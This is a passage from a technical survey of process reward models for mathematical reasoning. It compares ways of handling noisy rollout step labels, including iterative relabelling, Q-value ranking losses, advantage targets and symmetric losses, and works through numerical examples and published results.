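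Work on reinforcement learning without known answers raises the same concern. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) argues that rewards from a model's own outputs reinforce any mistake on which its samples agree, so it takes the reward from a different family of models. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when such training works. It examines whether the errors of two reward sources share a component, because only unrelated errors tend to cancel over a batch. The corresponding question for Xie and colleagues' method is whether the PRM errs in the same direction as the completer.

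### Telling correction from forgetting

The 13-point gain in ProcessBench F1 in the second stage may have come from the PRM learning the right labels for mislabelled steps, or merely from it no longer learning from doubtful labels. The second effect would require only a rule for dropping steps, without any relabelling.

The simplest check is to compare the final labels with human ones. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures confirmation bias by the accuracy of a model's own labels at the end of training. Xie and colleagues could measure label accuracy on PRM800K after each round, with separate counts for labels that were wrong before replacement and labels that were correct. If most of the wrong labels end up on the correct side of 0.5 and few of the correct ones cross it, the second stage corrects labels. The baseline has to be the PRM's scores before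 the first round, since a PRM can already disagree with a wrong label at that stage.

Such a check may need only a few hundred labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a PRM for writing software tests, with rollout labels based on relative progress. The researchers inspected 450 labels by hand and changed 46, or 10.2%. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, or somewhat more if errors cluster within solutions. This error rate is not directly comparable with the 32% on PRM800K, because the task differs and people who review an existing label may accept it too readily. But 450 labels would be enough to detect an improvement from 68% to 80%.

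A second experiment would drop every step whose label the rule replaces and otherwise train in the same way. If the resulting PRM also scored about 57, the replacement values would be contributing nothing. The results could differ because of the anchoring effect, since a replaced label holds back the PRM's score for a step that could move freely if the step were dropped.

The third control is more training on unchanged labels. The finished PRM trained for four passes and the PRM it started from for only one, so some of the gain could come from the extra passes. Ding and colleagues saw rapid overfitting after the first pass over their data, which makes this less likely. Liu and colleagues explain that more passes can hurt because a network first learns the pattern that most labels share, after which the gradients from correctly labelled examples shrink. The gradients from wrongly labelled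 examples then dominate, and the network memorises the wrong labels. If the second stage mainly prevents this memorisation, it is useful, but closer to early stopping than to label correction.

Human labels could also improve the replacement rule. *L2B* (2022) criticises bootstrapping with one fixed weight for every example, since the network can still fit wrong labels or replace them with poor ones. *L2B* instead uses a small, clean validation set to guide training. The thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 adapt to each step's score, but the rule does not check whether the score is more reliable than the label.

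### Other ways to relabel or model repairs

Another relabelling method from 2026 avoids continuations altogether. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) takes solutions from Math-Shepherd and measures how each step changes a language model's preference for the right answer over a plausible wrong one. In the coin problem, suppose the model gives 21 a probability of 0.3 and 42 a probability of 0.1 before step 3, and 0.2 and 0.5 after it. The label is the change in the log ratio:

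$$\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} - \ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} \approx -2.0$$

The negative value correctly marks step 3 as harmful. The paper reports that this method takes over 80% less time and computation than rollouts. But like rollout labels, these labels depend on the model used and measure progress towards the answer.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, deal with repairs inside the PRM instead of cleaning the labels. For each step t, their PRM predicts a break probability α, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability β, that it fixes an existing one. If g is the probability that the reasoning is sound, then

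$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If g is 0.95 after step 2 of the coin problem, and step 3 has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, g falls to 0.195. If the next step recalculates C(7,2), with α = 0.02 and β = 0.9, g recovers to 0.92. The PRM can therefore predict a correct final answer while scoring the wrong step low.

This also changes what the PRM learns from a correct answer. By Gan and colleagues' gradient formula, the correct answer in this example pushes down the break probability of step 3 with a strength of only 0.013. The strength would be 0.61 if the PRM had given the next step a repair probability of 0.05. Once the PRM detects a repair, the correct answer is only weak evidence for the wrong step. Xie and colleagues' judge achieves the same effect by cancelling votes.

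Gan and colleagues report that their PRM improves on the released Qwen PRM by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. They trained it on a fifth of PRM800K's human labels and on judge-filtered labels of final correctness, so these gains do not measure recovery from noisy rollout labels. They also started from Qwen3-4B, a newer base model than the Qwen PRM's.

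## Ranking and Q-value losses

A developer can also keep the noisy labels and change the loss. A ranking loss compares the scores of steps within a solution, whereas cross-entropy compares each step's score with its label. It is small when sound steps score well above unsound ones. A ranking loss may help if rollouts order the steps correctly even where their success rates are misleading.

Li and Li (2024) introduced the best-known ranking loss for PRMs in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* and called the resulting model a Process Q-value Model (PQM). In reinforcement learning, a Q-value measures how good an action is in a given situation. Here the action is a reasoning step, and its Q-value is the probability of reaching the right answer from that step. Soft rollout labels estimate this probability.

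### An order that survives a weak completer

Suppose a five-step solution has its first error at step 4, and the weaker of two completers succeeds 30% as often as the stronger one from every step. The success rates are invented. The other columns give the chance that a hard label based on eight continuations is wrong.

| Step | In truth | Success rate, strong completer | Hard label wrong | Success rate, weak completer | Hard label wrong |
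|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.80 | under 0.1% | 0.24 | 11% |
| 2 | correct | 0.85 | under 0.1% | 0.255 | 9% |
| 3 | correct | 0.90 | under 0.1% | 0.27 | 8% |
| 4 | wrong | 0.20 | 83% | 0.06 | 39% |
| 5 | follows from the error | 0.10 | 57% | 0.03 | 22% |

A soft label for step 3 would average 0.90 with one completer and 0.27 with the other, but both completers rank the five steps in the same order, with every sound step above the two unsound ones. A loss that depended only on this order would be the same with either completer's labels.

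Sampling error disturbs the order somewhat. With eight continuations per step, the weak completer succeeds more often from step 3 than from step 4 in about 80% of cases, equally often in 15% and less often in 5%. The strong completer almost never reverses the order. Hard labels lose much more information. They place the first error at step 4 in only 45% of cases with the weak completer and 17% with the strong one, because the strong completer usually repairs the error in at least one of the eight continuations.

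Li and Li trained on hard labels from the Math-Shepherd data, which do not include the continuations used to compute each label. PQM therefore starts from the same information as cross-entropy, the position of the first step labelled as an error. It takes the order of the steps from a theorem and does not use success rates.

### The ordering theorem

Let Q₀ be the probability of solving the problem before any step is on the page. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the correct steps in order, and w₁, w₂ and so on the wrong ones. Li and Li prove that for an ideal solver

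$$Q_{c_{|C|}} > \dots > Q_{c_2} > Q_{c_1} > Q_0 \gg Q_{w_1} > Q_{w_2} > \dots > Q_{w_{|W|}}$$

where |C| and |W| are the numbers of correct and wrong steps. Each correct step raises the chance of success and each further wrong step lowers it, with a wide gap between the two groups.

The proof assumes two things about the ideal solver. After correct reasoning, its next step is much more likely to be correct than wrong, and it is more likely to succeed from correct reasoning than from flawed reasoning. Suppose 95% of its first steps are correct, and it then succeeds 90% of the time from a correct step and 10% from a wrong one. Its initial chance of success, Q₀, is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. A correct first step raises that by 0.04, and a wrong one lowers it by 0.76, the wide gap in the theorem. If only 20% of first steps were correct, Q₀ would be 0.26. A correct step would then add 0.64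 and a wrong one would subtract only 0.16, so correct steps would still rank above wrong ones, but wrong steps would no longer fall far below Q₀.

The proof also assumes, incorrectly, that all correct partial solutions are equally promising. For example, if a solver that is bad at long lists decides to write one for the coin problem, the theorem ranks that correct step above the previous one, even though its true Q-value is lower.

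Li and Li checked the pattern using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a stand-in for the ideal solver. They ran 32 continuations from each step of 256 solutions, half of which were correct. Success rates were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, and they tended to rise along the correct steps. These are averages by position, so they don't show that the order holds within each solution. Some of the rise would appear anyway, because success rates tend to climb along solutions selected for ending correctly.

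### One solution under both losses

PQM's score for a step is the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), so a score of 0 means a 50% chance. Converting probabilities to log-odds doesn't change their order. The loss for one solution is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|} \log \frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t} e^{Q_{c_q}} + \sum_{w \in W} e^{Q_w+\zeta}}$$

Each term compares one correct step with the correct steps before it and all the wrong steps. The loss adds the margin ζ (zeta) to the wrong steps' scores, so a correct step ranks above a wrong one only if its score is more than ζ higher. The term for t = 0 represents the problem before any step, and Li and Li fix its score at 0.

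The table gives a worked example with a margin of 2 and invented scores for a solution with three correct steps and two wrong ones. The cross-entropy column uses the same scores, converted to probabilities.

| | Label | Score | Probability | Cross-entropy term | Ranking term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | – | 0 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Step 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
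| Step 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Step 4 | 0 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
| Step 5 | 0 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |

For step 2, for example, the ranking term is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{1}}{e^{0}+e^{0.5}+e^{1}+e^{-2+2}+e^{-3+2}} = -\ln\frac{2.72}{6.73} = 0.91$$

Cross-entropy averages 0.23 over the five steps. The ranking terms sum to 3.58, and dividing by the three correct steps gives a ranking loss of 1.19. The steps are already perfectly ordered, but the ranking loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart.

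Ranking is attractive because it does not depend on a problem's difficulty, but fixing the starting score at 0 partly undoes this advantage. In the theorem, Q₀ depends on the problem, whereas the loss sets it to a 50% chance for every problem. If the PRM scored all five steps 3 points lower because the problem was hard, their order would be the same, yet the ranking loss would rise from 1.19 to 2.29. Without the fixed starting score, the loss would not change.

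### When the labels misplace the first error

The scores in the table fit the true labels. The next table gives the losses for the same scores when the labels mark the first error one step too early or too late.

| First error according to the labels | Cross-entropy | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 (true) | 0.23 | 1.19 |
| Step 3 (underestimation) | 0.53 | 4.68 |
| Step 5 (overestimation) | 0.63 | 1.71 |

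Underestimation does far more damage to the ranking loss. Step 3 now counts as a wrong step, and its score, raised by the margin to 3.5, enters every remaining term. Training lowers the score of step 3 and raises the scores of steps 1 and 2, which moves them toward the wrong order. Under cross-entropy, the wrong label changes only the gradient for step 3.

Overestimation adds less to the ranking loss, but the resulting order is badly wrong. Step 4 becomes the last step labelled correct, so by the theorem it should score higher than all three sound steps.

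Ranking therefore still works with a uniformly weak completer, as long as the first error is labelled at the right step. It does not protect against a misplaced first error, which a weak completer can cause by failing eight times in a row from a correct step. In the two-completer example, the weak completer does this at least once in the first three steps in about 26% of cases.

### Choosing answers in 2024

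Li and Li trained PRMs from Deepseek-math-7b-base on Math-Shepherd and tested how well they picked a solution from up to 128 candidates. Three models generated the candidates, and every PRM ranked them by lowest step score. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with 128 candidates.

| Solving model | One sample | Cross-entropy | PQM, margin 2 | PQM, margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4% | 42.0% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
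| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |

The 11.6-point gain that the paper highlights is its largest on MATH500, and was achieved with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and a margin of 2. The cross-entropy PRM was at its weakest in that comparison, because its accuracy had fallen from 43.6% with eight candidates to 39.8% with 128. Averaged over the five candidate counts from 8 to 128, a margin of 2 gained 7.6 points with Llama-3-70B-Instruct but only 0.3 with the other two models. A margin of 4 gave a steadier gain, averaging 3.5 points across all three models.

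The pattern reverses on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems. With a margin of 2, PQM gained about 3.3 points with the two smaller models and 0.6 with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The improvement looks real overall, but its size depends heavily on the solving model and the problem set.

PQM also guided step-by-step search on MATH500 better than cross-entropy did. It scored 31.6% versus 26.4% with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and 29.2% versus 24.2% with Eurus-7b-sft.

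The margin matters more than the ranking itself. Li and Li varied the margin in a smaller run on 390,000 of the 440,000 solutions, leaving out the long ones. They again measured accuracy on MATH500 with 128 candidates.

| Margin | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 28.0% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 37.4% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 44.6% | 37.4% | 48.2% |
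| 8 | 44.6% | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 35.0% | 39.0% |

Without a margin, PQM scored well below the cross-entropy PRM with two of the three solving models, although that PRM had slightly more training data. Most of the benefit seems to come from separating the Q-values of correct and wrong steps. Li and Li attribute the poor results with a margin of 16 to such a large margin outweighing the order among correct steps.

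Li and Li also tested a version closer to the theorem, which ranks the wrong steps among themselves. With a margin of 4, it lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 4.4 points with 128 candidates. They attribute the drop to the labels, because Math-Shepherd marks every step after the first error as wrong without checking it. A third version kept only the first wrong step and averaged 43.1% over the three solving models, compared with 43.4% for the standard loss, so the later steps add little. In the table for that version, the rows for margins of 0 and 2 are identical in all 15 columns, and one is probably a copying error.

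Li and Li describe PQM as more sample-efficient than cross-entropy. With half of the training data, however, PRMs trained with the two losses scored 19.4% and 19.8% with 128 candidates, worse than a single random sample from MetaMath-Mistral-7B. The support for the claim comes mainly from the runs with three quarters of the data, where PQM scored 38.0% and cross-entropy scored 33.6%.

In one example from the paper, a solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 has a sign error at step 4. The cross-entropy PRM's score falls there from 0.85 to 0.63, while PQM's falls from 0.48 to 0.004. PQM marks the error more clearly, but it scores all three correct steps below 0.5, so it needs its own threshold. Its scores also don't follow the theorem closely. Li and Li print two fully correct solutions, and in both, the final step has the lowest score when it should have the highest.

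### Later tests on ProcessBench

Li and Li tested PQM only on choosing answers and guiding a search. Two papers from 2026 compared the losses on ProcessBench. Jia and colleagues trained both kinds of PRM on Math-Shepherd, with a margin of 2. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* used 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions with new labels from eight Qwen3-8B-Base rollouts per step.

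| Test | PRM's base model | F1, cross-entropy | F1, PQM | Answers, cross-entropy | Answers, PQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 27.8 | 38.1 | 53.8% | 52.0% |
| Jia and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.8 | 30.2 | – | – |
| *Contrastive Mutual Information* | Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7 | 37.9 | 45.4% | 44.0% |

In all three comparisons, PQM scored 8 to 10 points higher on ProcessBench than cross-entropy did with the same labels. It did not do better overall in either test of answer selection. These results are nearly the opposite of the 2024 evidence for PQM, which came entirely from answer selection.

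Part of the gain that Jia and colleagues found may come from tuning the threshold. They set PQM's threshold to 0.2, which gave the best F1 on MATH, and did not tune the classifier's. Math-Shepherd classifiers tend to mark nearly everything as correct, so a stricter threshold would probably help them. But the other paper chose the best threshold for every PRM and still found a gain of 10 points, so tuning is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

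With the larger base model, PQM's gain came from the harder sources. Its F1 was 12.8 points higher on MATH, 15.8 on OlympiadBench and 16.4 on Omni-MATH, but 3.5 lower on GSM8K. This may be because each wrong step appears in every term of the ranking loss, so errors carry more weight than under cross-entropy. That would make the PRM stricter, which helps where a classifier misses most errors. This explanation is untested. If it is correct, PQM's advantage comes partly from the ranking and partly from a better balance between right and wrong steps.

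The same paper on contrastive mutual information also reports results for PQM trained on the paper's own labels, which measure how a step changes a model's preference for the right answer. With these labels, PQM scored 35.6 and cross-entropy scored 34.6. The ranking loss therefore made a large difference with rollout labels but almost none with the paper's labels, as one would expect if it compensates for something specific to rollouts.

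The comparison on answers is less controlled because Jia and colleagues ranked solutions by their lowest step score for PQM but by the product of the step scores for the classifier. PQM did worse than the classifier with two solving models and better with the third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

A ProcessBench score of 38 is still low. It is below the 40.1 that the Qwen team got by training with cross-entropy on 860,000 of its own solutions, and far below the scores of PRMs trained on judge-checked labels. Neither paper tried the ranking loss on such labels, so it is unclear whether combining the two would give both gains.

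### Advantages and entropy-regularised targets

Two related methods keep success rates but turn them into different targets. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward for a step should measure progress, meaning the change in the chance of success from before the step to after it:

$$A_t = Q_t - Q_{t-1}$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference an advantage. In the example with two completers, step 4 has an advantage of −0.70 with the strong completer and −0.21 with the weak one. Both are clearly negative, whereas the raw success rates of 0.20 and 0.06 are hard to interpret without knowing the rates before the step. The size of the advantage still depends on the completer, which the ratio in Zhao and colleagues' labelling rule would correct. Subtracting one noisy estimate from another also increases the sampling error.

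Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, the prover, instead of the model solving the problem. The choice of prover matters because one that solves every problem, or none, would have nearly the same success rate before and after almost any step. They report that search with their PRMs is over 8% more accurate than with outcome reward models, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. The baseline has no step labels, so these figures don't measure recovery from noisy ones.

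In a closer comparison, the paper on contrastive mutual information added advantages from a small prover, Qwen2-1.5B-Math, to ordinary soft labels. ProcessBench F1 rose from 27.7 to 36.6, but labelling generated 2.4 times as many tokens. On the MATH part of the benchmark, F1 rose by five points, while a measure of how well the scores separate right from wrong steps across all thresholds barely changed (0.757 compared with 0.759). The improvement there may lie in how scores change within a solution, which matters for finding the first error.

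The second method, from *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), changes how the results of continuations combine into one label. If a share m of them succeed, the target is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1-m+m\,e^{\eta}\right)$$

where η sets how optimistic the label is. As η approaches 0, the target approaches the ordinary soft label, and as η grows, it approaches the any-success hard label. One success in eight gives 0.125 at the first extreme, 0.29 with η = 2 and 0.79 with η = 10. The paper also describes a pessimistic counterpart for continuations from a strong model, which gives more weight to failures.

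For any fixed η, the target still rises with the success rate, so the method doesn't change the order of the steps. A sound step from which every continuation failed still gets 0.

### Losses that tolerate flipped labels

Statistical theory offers a more direct route to tolerating wrong labels. Let L(r, 1) and L(r, 0) be the losses for a score r when the label is 1 and 0. A loss is symmetric if the two add up to the same constant C for every score. If each label y flips with probability η, now an error rate, the expected loss is

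$$(1-\eta)\,L(r,y)+\eta\,L(r,1-y) = (1-2\eta)\,L(r,y)+\eta\,C$$

The last part doesn't depend on the score, so the best score is the same as with clean labels as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) states the result for any number of classes. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) gives the limit as (k − 1)/k for k classes, or one half when k = 2.

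| Sum of the losses for labels 1 and 0 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 | Score 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.39 | 2.41 | 4.62 |

Absolute error meets the condition because (1 − r) + r is always 1. Cross-entropy fails it because its sum grows without limit as the score approaches 0 or 1. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh et al., 2017) confirmed in experiments that cross-entropy is sensitive to wrong labels and absolute error is robust to them.

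They also found that absolute error slows training for the same reason that it is robust to wrong labels. If a PRM scores a sound step at 0.95 and the label is wrongly 0, the gradient on the log-odds is 0.95 with cross-entropy and 0.0475 with absolute error. Absolute error thus cuts the wrong label's effect to a twentieth, but it also weakens the correction from a right label when the PRM has badly misjudged a step. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* describes mixtures of absolute error and cross-entropy as a compromise.

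Rollout errors don't fit the simple noise model, because they depend on the step. A flexible PRM could still learn the right labels if they were in the majority for every kind of step. In the example with two completers, hard labels from the weak one mark the faulty step 4 as correct 39% of the time, so absolute error would favour the right label. Labels from the strong one mark it as correct 83% of the time, so absolute error would push the PRM towards full confidence that the step is correct, while cross-entropy would push it towards 0.83. Like Xie and colleagues' iterative relabelling, a symmetric loss strengthens the majority label whether or not it is right.

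Nobody appears to have published a test of a symmetric loss on automatic step labels. Squared error isn't symmetric, but it limits how much any one wrong label can add to the loss. The evidence on it is mixed. In the paper on contrastive mutual information, a model trained with squared error scored 31.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for one trained with cross-entropy on the same rollout labels. In Li and Li's experiments with hard labels, models trained with squared error chose the correct answer less often than those trained with cross-entropy in 14 of 15 settings on MATH500.

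The closest theoretical work concerns reward models that learn from pairs of answers, where a person or model has said which answer is better. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that a symmetric loss preserves the best reward function even when labels flip more often in one direction than in the other. Pairs of steps have the same form, but PQM's loss is not symmetric. For one correct and one wrong step, leaving out the fixed starting score, it is

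$$\ln\left(1+e^{\zeta-z}\right), \qquad z = Q_c - Q_w$$

which grows without limit when a label reverses a pair that the PRM has confidently put in the right order. A sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᶻ), never exceeds 1 and would meet the condition. It might make ranking less vulnerable to a misplaced first error, though the proof assumes fixed flip rates, and rollouts reverse pairs more often on some problems than on others.
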